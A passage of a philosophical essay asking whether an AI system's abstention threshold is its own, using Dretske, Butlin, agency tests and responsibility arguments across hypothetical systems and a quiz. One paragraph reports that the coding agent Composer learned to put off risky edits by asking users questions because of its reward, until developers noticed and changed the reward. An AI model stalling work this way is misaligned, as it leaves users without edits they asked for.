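Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's main distinction, between triggering and structuring causes, with a friend's garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat and closed a circuit that started the door's motor. The structuring cause explains why a rise in temperature has this effect, and why the thermostat works the garage door rather than the air conditioner. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did the wiring as a joke. In Dretske's own example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving the mouse triggers the movement of a computer cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring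 causes.

Dretske also uses the notion of indication. One thing indicates another if the two reliably go together, as a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates strong growth in the tree's fifth year. Nobody has to notice the connection for it to exist.

1. A behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes an output. In a thermostat, a strip bends and the furnace starts. In a trained rat, the sight of a light leads to the pressing of a lever.
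2. A full explanation of a behaviour includes its structuring cause, the reason why this internal state leads to this output and not to some other.
3. In the thermostat, the strip controls the furnace because a designer knew that its curvature indicates the temperature. The explanation depends on the designer's knowledge and aims.
4. The rat gets food for pressing the lever only when the light is on. An internal state that indicates the light gradually comes to cause pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light. Nobody needs to know anything about the state for this to happen.
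5. A state that gains control over behaviour in this way acquires the function of indicating the light. It can fail at that function, so it can misrepresent as well as represent.
6. In the rat, therefore, what an internal state means helps to explain the animal's own behaviour. In the thermostat, the explanation leads back to what the designer knew.

Dretske's view of which systems pass this test changed. In a 1985 lecture, he grouped a dog trained to sniff out marijuana with machines, because the dog reacts to a sign and not to what the sign means. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objected that Dretske's account of how people learn what a doorbell means applies equally to a dog that learns that a bell means food. In Dretske's 1988 book, conditioned animals are the central example. Yet in 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, since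 nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds this claim surprising because the 1988 book mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

### A tuned cut-off and a trained one

Suppose System A has a confidence of 0.62 in an answer and prints "I don't know". The low score is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that an engineer ran the model on labelled questions, saw that answers scoring above 0.8 were correct often enough, and wrote the comparison with 0.8 into the program. The score controls the output because of what it indicates, as the metal strip does. But the engineer found out what the score indicates, so any learning about the threshold took place in the engineer.

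Model B is more like the rat. In the puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, models trained with and without a penalty both wrote that they were stuck. The internal states behind such remarks probably indicated failure in both, but only training with the penalty made those states cause abstaining. The rat's food depended on the light as well as the lever. Similarly, "I don't know" scored above average only on puzzles where the model's attempts failed more often than they succeeded. The developers didn't have to know which internal states indicated failure.

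The contrast is less clear when a program chooses A's threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses labelled images to find a cut-off that meets an error limit, so no engineer has to look at the scores. In both cases, an engineer started a separate program that used feedback to alter either A's threshold or B's weights. If one could say that the search program learned and A's classifier did not, one could also say that the program that adjusted B's weights learned and B did not.

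The two systems differ in how much the engineer settled in advance. A's search adjusts only the threshold, because the engineer has already made low scores lead to refusals. B's training had to create the link between signs of failure and abstaining, and could have used any signal in the network that correlated with failure. Dretske's structuring question is why this state leads to this output. For A, most of the answer is still the engineer's decision, even if a program picked the value 0.8.

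Many systems combine a learned confidence signal with a hand-set threshold, as Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison model did. Learning explains why the model's inner signs of doubt lead it to state "62%", but an engineer's decision explains why the system doesn't answer at 62%. By Dretske's argument, the monitoring is the model's own and the control is not. Treating the model and the program that applies the threshold as one system doesn't change this much. If someone fits a thermostat with a sensor that learned to read temperatures, the sensor's learning still doesn't explain why cold starts the furnace.

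Dretske's test also requires more evidence than the steering experiment on Gemma provides. The experiment doesn't show whether training gave the internal state its role because of what that state indicates.

### Learning without a goal

Butlin argues that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet received an image and assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories. It then received the correct label, and its weights changed to make that label more probable. Some pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which can perform its function well or badly but is not an agent.

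AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and the system's actions affect which situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to accept less reward now for a better position later.

Butlin illustrates this with a system that learned to play Atari video games. For each action a in each situation s, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

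R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there, and γ a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a quiz allows players to ask for a hint. Asking earns nothing, but it leads to a situation in which answering is worth 1 point on average. If the estimate for asking starts at 0 and γ is 0.9, the expression equals 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimated value of asking for a hint therefore rises, although the hint itself earned no points.

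Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and thinks it is what makes a learner an agent. On this view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and rewards. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the test, because its predictions during training never affected its later inputs. A system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move also fails. A reinforcement learner remains an agent when engineers freeze its weights after training, because the earlier learning still explains its outputs. So B's fixed weights during the quiz wouldn't by themselves disqualify it.

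### Abstaining as a single step

B's training used rewards, but it consisted of separate questions, and declining one had no effect on the next. Butlin discusses a similar problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. He says that systems that solve bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face. If each of B's responses counts as one output, B's training was much like a bandit problem with a new question each time, and B is not an agent.

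However, a language model writes its response one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Butlin allows that a language model could produce words for the sake of later words if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences. Training with GRPO seems to meet both conditions. It resembles Monte Carlo control, which credits each action with all the reward that came after it. Butlin considers Monte Carlo control sufficient for agency, even though a system using it needn't represent where its actions lead.

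So the verdict depends on whether B reasons before saying "I don't know". If B replies immediately, it either guesses or declines, and the question is over. If B reasons first, it must also either continue or stop. By breaking off its reasoning, the penalty-10 puzzle model could avoid the extra loss for exceeding the length limit. This looks like instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense.

Butlin offers a test for minimal agency, not for who owns a particular piece of control. The test therefore doesn't imply that a threshold becomes a model's own merely because the model reasons before it answers, which would be strange. D, the person in the quiz, also makes a single choice when leaving a question blank, and nobody denies that D is an agent for that reason. Agency depends on whether the answerer has goals at all, not on whether each decision has later effects.

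Even if B lacks goals, its threshold can have a function. Butlin accepts that learning from feedback can give functions to features of a system, much as natural selection gives the heart its function. If B's threshold stopped working, it would be malfunctioning by a standard that comes from B's own history. System A's threshold can malfunction too, but only by the engineer's standard.

### Innate caution and the person in the quiz

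A bird might hatch with a disposition to flee from a shadow only when it is fairly sure the shadow is a hawk. Natural selection, rather than anything that has happened to the bird, would explain this threshold. Dretske's argument implies that the bird's caution is not its own, which seems wrong to many people.

Dretske excludes such cases partly because of plants. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so some internal state must track the season and cause the change, but we wouldn't say that thought governs the plant's behaviour. If an innate link were enough, the plant would qualify along with the bird. A softer view is that an animal's innate threshold becomes its own to the extent that experience adjusts it. On that view, a threshold that never changes still isn't the bird's own.

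The same problem arises for people. Nobody knows how much of the stubborn caution shown by participants in Arnold and colleagues' experiments was learned and how much was inborn. We don't normally wait to find out before treating people's caution as their own.

D presents a further difficulty, because D became careful after hearing the scoring rule and didn't acquire the threshold of 0.8 through rewards. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plan your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. In the same way, a confidence of 0.85 leads D to answer when a mistake loses 4 points and to stay silent when it loses 9. Conditioning of the kind Dretske describes links an internal state to an output, so it can't explain why one state has two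 effects.

The natural reply is that learning can link a combination of states to an output. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could produce such a link. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with varying penalties is some evidence that it can. But the model's adjustments were small, and unlike the students in Haifa, it had already been trained with those penalties. So Dretske's argument fits B well, but it fits D, the clearest example of someone with their own threshold, only if D's earlier learning was much more general.

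### Exact duplicates

Suppose a file of random numbers happened to contain exactly B's weights. A model running on that file would answer and decline the same questions as B, through the same internal steps. By Dretske's argument, only B's threshold would be its own, because the duplicate never learned anything.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms in a swamp by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use the case against theories that base meaning on a history of selection or learning. Swampman seems to have thoughts but has no such history. Ludwig makes the point by imagining someone who has existed for five minutes. We would readily explain this person's actions by citing reasons, so such explanations can't be claims about the distant past.

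Butlin accepts that a chance replica of a person would not be an agent at first. He also argues against ignoring history. AlexNet and the Atari player produce their outputs for very different reasons, but neither does much reasoning as it produces them, so a test based only on reasoning at that moment would not easily distinguish them.

Some other relations depend on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture resembles both equally, but it is a photo of Judy because she was involved in producing it. Whether a system owns a threshold could depend on history in the same way, as moral responsibility does on some accounts.

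The drawback of this defence is that we couldn't tell B from its chance duplicate by testing them, just as we can't tell from the photo alone which twin it shows. Someone who had to rely on one of the two would have no reason to prefer B. If ownership is supposed to make a difference to what a system can do, a difference in history alone can't be enough for ownership.

Ordinary copies are easier to deal with. When a company runs a trained model on many machines, the training explains why each copy has its weights, so each copy's outputs are still the result of learning. But if an engineer worked out B's weights from theory and typed them in, the engineer's knowledge would be the structuring cause, and the case would be like the thermostat.

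### Whether meaning does the explaining

Ludwig's most serious objection is that an internal state's meaning comes too late to explain how the state gained control over behaviour. According to Dretske, a state comes to represent something only when it gains that control because of what it indicates. So the explanation is what the state indicated before it represented anything.

Beckermann's dog example supports this. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen, and its owner decides to ring the bell only when it rains. The bell now means rain, but at the next ring the dog will still run to the kitchen, because its behaviour depends on what the bell accompanied in the past. Thresholds can fail in the same way, as they did with the deceptive questions in Haifa.

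Hofmann and Schulte, whom Butlin cites for further criticism of Dretske, extend the objection. They argue that facts about what a state indicates are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about what it means, but that the real causes are facts about what occurred together. In B's case, certain internal states occurred together with failures on particular training puzzles. Training could make such a state a cause of abstaining without any general connection between the state and failure. If, by chance, the model failed all the long training puzzles, training could have made length a cause of abstaining even if length had nothing to do with errors elsewhere.

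Ludwig considers the reply that meaning is still relevant because it points to the real causes. If we say that B declined because it represented its answer as doubtful, we convey that something in B used to occur with failure. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't simply mention the past correlation. A better reply here is to drop the claim about meaning and keep the contrast in how the threshold came about. In B, the occurrences of signs and failures changed the model directly through training, whereas in A, similar occurrences in the test data led an engineer to write a line of code. This contrast remains whether we call the structuring causes meanings, correlations or coincidences. But it no longer shows that a state's meaning explains the system's behaviour, which was why Dretske cared about learning.

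It is also hard to say what a learned state means. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, points out that the rat's internal state indicates the light, but it also indicates that a switch is closed and that pressing the lever will bring food. He sees no clear way to decide which of these it has the function of indicating. The state that makes B abstain might likewise mean that the answer is probably wrong, that the puzzle is taking too long, or that answering will lose points. Only the first is a judgement of confidence. In System A, the engineer fixes what the score means by using it as a probability of being correct. The score therefore has a clearer meaning than B's learned state, even if that meaning comes from someone else.

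Another criticism is that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what role meaning plays on each occasion. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that this criticism was common and argues that an extension of Dretske's metaphysics can answer it. This gap matters less for deciding whose threshold it is, because that depends on a lasting disposition, and a structuring cause is the right kind of cause to explain one.

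### Evolution, engineers and borrowed meaning

Butlin reports that Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning should be necessary, when evolution or design could establish the same links between the world, internal states and behaviour. Dennett regards evolved and engineered design as alike. His view challenges a common distinction between derived and underived meaning. A stop sign has derived meaning because people agreed on what it should mean, whereas thoughts seem to have their meaning without any such agreement. If an engineer's design gives A's confidence score only derived meaning, like the stop sign's, one can ask why design by natural selection should give an animal's internal states underived meaning, like that of thoughts. The same question applies to learning, because an animal's ability to learn is itself a product of natural selection.

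A simple reason to require learning is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying because it gives no reason to exclude them. He suggests that an idea of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook could provide some further support for the requirement. A system is autonomous, in their sense, to the extent that it doesn't depend on its designers' knowledge or, more generally, on the information that went into its initial form.

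Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. A's threshold depends entirely on what the engineer knew if the engineer picked it by hand. If a search program picked it, the value came from data, but the engineer still decided that the score would determine when A refuses. B's developers chose the penalty, but the results of B's own attempts determined which signs of failure would make it abstain.

This allows a reply to Dennett that doesn't rank natural selection above engineers. Both can fix a response before an individual has any experience, and learning changes the response afterwards. The bird's innate caution would then be no more its own than the setting is the thermostat's. Anyone who rejects this has to accept that natural selection can make a threshold an animal's own, and then needs a different reason to exclude engineers. One possible reason is that engineers, unlike natural selection,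 know what the threshold is for.

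## Who or what would change the threshold if the costs changed

One can ask what would happen to a threshold in different circumstances, instead of where it came from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or way of responding, if their actions affected the world differently. A confidence threshold is part of a system's policy. Unlike Dretske's argument, this definition doesn't require a history of learning, so a chance duplicate of a person would satisfy it just as the person does.

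The definition separates systems that act for reasons from things that happen to be well placed. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

### The mouse and the thermostat

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

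0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that starts going left after this change is adapting its policy.

The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for example over repeated trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this doesn't count against its being an agent. The outcome must also matter to the system. A person who doesn't care about quiz points may ignore a new penalty and still be an agent, because they would respond to a change in something they do care about.

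The test can also help identify what a system is aiming at. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means of getting the cheese. Similarly, if an experimenter stopped paying for points, a participant who wanted only the money would no longer adjust to the penalty.

Suppose a thermostat controls a heater, and someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment,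 but the finished policy generally won't adapt, because its weights are frozen.

### A mistake now costs 20 points

Suppose the quiz's penalty for a wrong answer rises overnight from 4 points to 20. The best threshold then rises from 0.80 to 20/21, or about 0.95. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 used to gain 0.5 points on average and now loses 1.1 (0.9 − 2.0).

| Case | Who has to notice | What has to change | How long it takes |
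|---|---|---|---|
| A, configuration file | An engineer | One number in the file | Minutes, once the engineer knows |
| B, trained with a penalty of 4 | The developers | The penalty in training, and then the model's weights | A training run and a release |
| C, penalty in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | One sentence of the prompt | Until the next question |
| D, a person | D, from an announcement or a score | D's caution | Until the next question |

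The entry for C relies on the quiz's assumption that the model responds to stated payoffs. Many real models barely respond to them, and people usually respond too little.

A delay in changing the threshold can lose a system many points. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation comes in degrees, and that one can measure how fast and how well a system adapts. A common measure of how well it adapts is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. Suppose a hundred questions a day get a confidence of 0.9. Answering them all now loses 110 points on average, while declining them all loses nothing. The regret is 110 points if A's engineer takes a day to edit the file, and about 10,000 if B's developers take three months to release a new version.

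The developers could limit the damage by having a program withhold B's answers when B's confidence is below 0.95. This works only because the new threshold is higher than the old one. If the penalty had instead fallen to 1, lowering the threshold to 0.5, no outside program could have recovered the answers that B had learned not to give when its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.8.

So once B is frozen, it doesn't adjust itself any more than A's configuration file does, and it is harder to correct. Counting the developers as part of B and the engineer as part of A doesn't distinguish the two either, since both would then adapt.

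The result is even more awkward if A's file contains the penalty L instead of the threshold, and the program computes L/(1 + L). Someone still has to type in the new penalty, 20, just as someone has to tell C and D about it. All three then work out a stricter threshold, and the formula does this more accurately than most people.

D adapts better than the program when other kinds of penalties change. Suppose the penalty for a mistake is still 4, but staying silent now loses 2 points. Answering is better when p − 4(1 − p) > −2, which gives p > 0.4. D can tell from an announcement of the change that silence has become less attractive, whereas the program would still use 0.8 because its formula has no term for the penalty for silence. MacDermott and colleagues measure a system's robustness by the range of changes it adapts to. By that measure D is much more robust than the formula, but the difference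 is one of degree, and an engineer could narrow it by adding more terms.

### Models that keep learning

B's weights are frozen because its developers stopped training it, but some companies keep training their models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor's developer updates Tab using data on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, while most providers release a new model every few months.

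In a simplified version of Tab's training, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. These rewards imply a threshold of 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%, which Tab learns through training. GitHub Copilot worked more like System A in 2022. According to an outside analysis that the Cursor team cites, a separate small model scored each suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

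If programmers begin to reject more of Tab's suggestions, continued training will make Tab more selective. But if they accept as many as before while each unwanted suggestion becomes five times as disruptive, the threshold should rise to 1.25/(0.75 + 1.25), or about 63%. A rejected suggestion would still earn −0.25, so training, however frequent, would keep moving Tab towards 25% until an engineer changed the reward.

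Continued training can also make a model more cautious without anyone intending it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which gets a new version as often as every five hours. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Its developers saw this in their monitoring and changed the reward, since otherwise Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Composer had adapted to its rewards, as the definition requires of an agent, but people had to change those rewards because they didn't match what users needed.

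### A hand-written routine that adjusts

Engineers can also write code that changes a threshold in response to results. An early method, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), works with predictions that consist of a set of possible answers. It aims to leave the right answer out of the set only a chosen share of the time, α. After each prediction, the program updates a working error level:

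new level = old level + γ(α − error).

Here error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. A lower level produces larger sets, which are less likely to miss. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nineteen hits, and the level is stable on average when 5% of the predictions miss.

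*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies a related idea to abstention. In its main example, a hospital uses a language model to answer clinical questions, and no more than 5% of the released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. A program around the model keeps a running score for each of 15 candidate cut-offs. Each answer that a cut-off would have released raises its score if correct and lowers it if wrong. At the largest step the method allows, an error halves the score, and recovering takes 27 correct answers. The program uses the loosest cut-off whose score is high enough, and releases nothing if there isn't one.

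Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 16 deliberately difficult orderings of questions. A fixed threshold exceeded the error limit in 14 of them. Their program never exceeded it, though in nine of the orderings it stayed within the limit by releasing no answers.

This program responds to how often answers are wrong, not how much harm a wrong answer does. If the hospital decided that wrong answers had become five times as harmful, the automatic check would return the same results, and someone would have to lower the 5% limit.

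Adjusting to costs is not much harder if the program can observe them. Suppose System A receives its quiz score after each answer, averages the points lost on its last ten mistakes, and uses that average as L. After one mistake at the new penalty, the average is 5.6 and the threshold is 0.85. The threshold rises to 0.92 after five such mistakes and 0.95 after ten. If one answer in ten is wrong at first, ten mistakes take about a hundred answers, and more as the stricter threshold makes mistakes rarer. The program, which an engineer wrote, can make this adjustment without any engineer knowing that the penalty changed.

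*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines routines that get feedback only on the answers they release. They can learn how risky a group of questions is only by answering some of them. If A's model improved so much that answers with a confidence of 0.85 were nearly always right, a routine of this kind with a threshold of 0.95 would still withhold those answers and get no feedback on them. The hospital's program avoids this problem because it checks every answer before deciding whether to release it.

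D can adapt without first making mistakes, because an announcement that the costs have changed is enough. MacDermott and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models at the level of learning from others, since people can teach them some things in the prompt. The self-adjusting version of A adapts only through experience, while D can also plan and learn from others.

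The self-adjusting program still does better on this test than B, although B's threshold came from learning and the program's rule came from an engineer. Dretske's argument gives the opposite ranking, because it depends on what made the threshold what it is rather than on what keeps it suited to its purpose. Both probably matter. But adaptation seems too easy to make a threshold a system's own, since averaging ten losses is enough. It may also be too strict a requirement for people, since the participants who stayed too cautious in Arnold and colleagues' experiments would fail it.

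### Agency relative to a frame

All these verdicts depend on what one counts as the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from a common account that says a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

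They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues' own observation that the result of the test depends on which variables one includes. Goals are a matter of choice because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be described as having that goal.

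Adaptation is the least obvious of the four. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs seems adaptive, but one can also call it fixed, because it always gives the same output for the same input. C, for example, has weights as frozen as B's and, leaving aside randomness, always responds to the same prompt and question in the same way. It adapts if one treats the prompt as a change in its circumstances, but not if one treats the prompt as part of the input.

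If we count only the language model as the hospital's system, the cut-off lies outside the system, so it isn't the model's. A system that includes both the model and the program becomes more careful after errors. If it also includes the staff who set the 5% limit, it can respond to a change in costs too.

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for business software. An agent built on a language model experiments with records, for example by changing an item's quantity and seeing that the total changes too. It keeps the rules it infers in a list outside the model and edits the list when the software's rules change. The language model never changes, so the system adapts only if the list counts as part of it.

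### Why some boundaries are better than others

Abel and colleagues call the choices behind a frame arbitrary, but they leave open how to choose one and mention usefulness for prediction and explanation as a possible standard. Their argument is philosophical, and it shows at most that several frames are available, not that all of them are equally good. A boat has one speed relative to the water and another relative to the shore, but the crew needs the speed relative to the shore to work out when they will reach the harbour.

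A frame can be worse because it leaves out the part where the decision is made. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their method identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the blueprint is left out, the method identifies the thermometer as a decision, because people would have made a different thermometer if temperature had a different scale. They consider both descriptions reasonable for different purposes.

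The same thing happens with System A. In a model with only the threshold and the costs, the threshold appears to adapt, since the file would have contained a different number if the costs had been different. But the adaptation depends on the engineer, whom this model leaves out. If the costs change while the engineer is on holiday, the number stays at 0.8. A model that includes the engineer is therefore better for predicting what happens overnight.

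This suggests looking for the smallest system that would still adapt to the change. For the original A, that system must include the engineer. For the version that averages its losses, it includes the routine but not the language model. The routine would still adjust if the model were replaced by any other source of answers and confidence scores, so it would be misleading to say that the language model had become more careful. For C, the smallest system must include the model, because the prompt states only a penalty and the model works out how to respond to it.

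D probably has no part that adjusts the threshold and can be separated from the rest of the person as cleanly as A's routine can be separated from its model. D's caution depends on understanding the announcement, remembering it and caring about the points, and D uses the same abilities to answer the questions and to do much else. If the smallest adapting system were instead a small region of D's brain, the threshold would be that region's and not D's.

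Physical separation also matters. MacDermott and colleagues list separation from the environment as one dimension of agency, and their examples are a cell wall, skin and the encryption of a company's internal emails. D has the same skin in the quiz, at work and on the witness stand, so the boundary doesn't depend on which decision we want to explain. The line between A's model and its program is much less stable, because an engineer can move the comparison from one side to the other in an afternoon.

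The answer still depends partly on the observer's purpose. A hospital that buys the model and the program as one product has good reason to ask whether the product adapts, while a developer who wants to use the model elsewhere needs to know what it does without the program. Both can get a correct answer, as long as the developer doesn't credit the model with an adjustment that only the whole product makes.

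## Whether training only moves the designer's choice from the threshold to the rewards

However well a system adapts, somebody usually still has to decide how bad a mistake is. A critic can therefore argue that Model B is in the same position as System A. A's engineer set a threshold of 0.8 and B's developers set a penalty of 4, but each number can be calculated from the other, so on this view they chose the same threshold.

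### Choosing 4 and choosing 0.8

The quiz's threshold formula extends to any set of rewards. If a correct answer earns r, an abstention a, and a wrong answer w, answering is the better choice when

p > (a − w) / (r − w).

For example, rewards of 10, 6 and −10 give a threshold of 16/20, the same as B's. If the developers keep the first two rewards at 1 and 0, each threshold corresponds to exactly one penalty, so they can choose either number and calculate the other.

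The objection assumes that the rewards determine the trained model's threshold, and that whoever chooses the rewards therefore chooses the threshold. The first assumption holds for an ideal learner, which finishes training with calibrated confidence and the policy that earns the highest average reward. For such a learner, choosing 4 fixes the threshold just as surely as entering 0.8 directly.

Real training is less exact. At the highest penalty, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained never answered, and Composer learned to put off risky edits, although nobody had asked it to. Trained policies can also differ in more than their cut-off, so a penalty may change what a model answers as well as whether it answers.

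The two choices also differ when a model is poorly calibrated. A penalty still corresponds to a particular success rate, but the engineer has to check what success rate a threshold corresponds to. Suppose a model's internal score is 0.95 on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and higher scores go with higher success rates. If an engineer sets the threshold at 0.8 without correcting the scale, the system will answer many questions on which it is right less than 80% of the time. Training with a penalty of 4 pushes the model towards answering only above 0.95, because the rewards depend on whether answers are right and not on the score.

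The second assumption also needs a qualification, because a developer who picked rewards of 1, 0 and −1 as convenient round numbers doesn't seem to have chosen a threshold of 0.5 in the way A's engineer chose 0.8.

None of this gives the model more control, though. If a typing error put 0.9 in A's file, nobody would have chosen that threshold, but it wouldn't be A's own either. Even if B's training went slightly wrong and left it with a threshold of 0.77, the developers would still have decided how much a mistake should count. The objection is stronger when it is about that decision rather than the exact number.

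### A reward function the agent didn't choose

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, turned this worry into a general argument about moral responsibility in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a May 2026 talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. The talk uses a toy agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes.

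1. A reinforcement learner finds out which actions bring the most reward. A designer or biology has to specify what counts as reward before the learning starts.
2. An agent that knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes will choose only what its reward function favours. The toy agent can end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't knowingly and competently choose them over cheese.
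3. Learning can't correct the reward function, because the reward function is the standard for what counts as an improvement.
4. An agent with a bad reward function therefore can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and it can't learn its way to a better reward function.
5. Intuitively, such an agent isn't morally responsible for its bad actions.

Sripada concludes that no reinforcement learner can be truly responsible for what it does. This would include people if human minds work by reinforcement learning, which he treats as an open empirical question. Older arguments for the same kind of scepticism rely on the distant past and the laws of nature, or on the premise that people must be responsible for their preferences before they can be responsible for their actions. Sripada's argument relies on neither, but on one part of the agent's design.

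A larger, more realistic set of choices wouldn't make the control the agent's own, since the same reward function would still rank the outcomes. Randomness would only make the agent harder to predict. Designers could instead let the agent learn its own reward function. Suppose B could pick its own penalty, and training rewarded it for penalties that left users satisfied. B would then have some influence over the penalty of 4, but Sripada would point out that someone had chosen user satisfaction as the goal in advance.

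Another suggestion is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. Sripada replies that a designer could equally have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require. Such an agent might conclude that deceiving others is wrong, but that conclusion would not affect what it does.

The last reply Sripada considers is that reward functions are like prior beliefs. In Bayesian learning, people who start with different probabilities end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, as long as nobody starts at 0 or 1. Agents might likewise start with different aims and converge on the right ones. Sripada thinks this comparison matches the wrong parts. Beliefs correspond to an agent's policy, since both change with learning. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for judging beliefs, which evidence doesn't change.

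Premise 2 is persuasive partly because of the word "competently". A kind person whose reward function ranks kindness first can't knowingly and competently be cruel, yet few of us would withhold praise for that reason. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons (De Marco and Cyr, 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*). On that view, Sripada's example would excuse only agents with bad reward functions.

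The argument is also about an agent that pursues its reward, and B may not be one. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes using value to decide from using it only to learn. Some learning methods use rewards to make actions more or less likely, and the agent doesn't need to consult any measure of value when it acts. GRPO works much like this. So the penalty of 4 shaped B's weights, but nothing in the finished model has to represent that a mistake loses 4 points. D, the person in the quiz, knows the penalty while deciding and can ask whether it matters.

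de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk from the same symposium, questions whether rewards are what people aim at in the first place. On this account, a reward signal is evidence about value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Reflection can correct the impression. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. People could likewise come to see their fear of a wrong answer as misleading. But de Font-Reaulx also holds that what the mind ultimately tries to track never changes, so on this point he doesn't escape Sripada's third premise.

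### The neuroscientists and the goddess

Philosophers have long used stories about manipulation to ask whether someone else's design can deprive a person of responsibility. The usual target is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. De Marco and Cyr give the common form of the argument: a manipulated person isn't responsible, that person doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic world, and so nobody in such a world is responsible.

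*Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) summarises the best-known version, Derk Pereboom's, which has four cases. In each, a man named Plum decides to kill a man named White for selfish reasons. The table puts a milder version beside them. Suppose a quiz states no penalty, so D's caution depends only on how much D minds being wrong.

| Case | Plum | D |
|---|---|---|
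| 1 | Neuroscientists make him reason more selfishly just before he decides | Neuroscientists make D mind a mistake as much as losing 4 points, up from 2 |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him at birth to reason selfishly much of the time | Neuroscientists program D at birth to mind mistakes that much |
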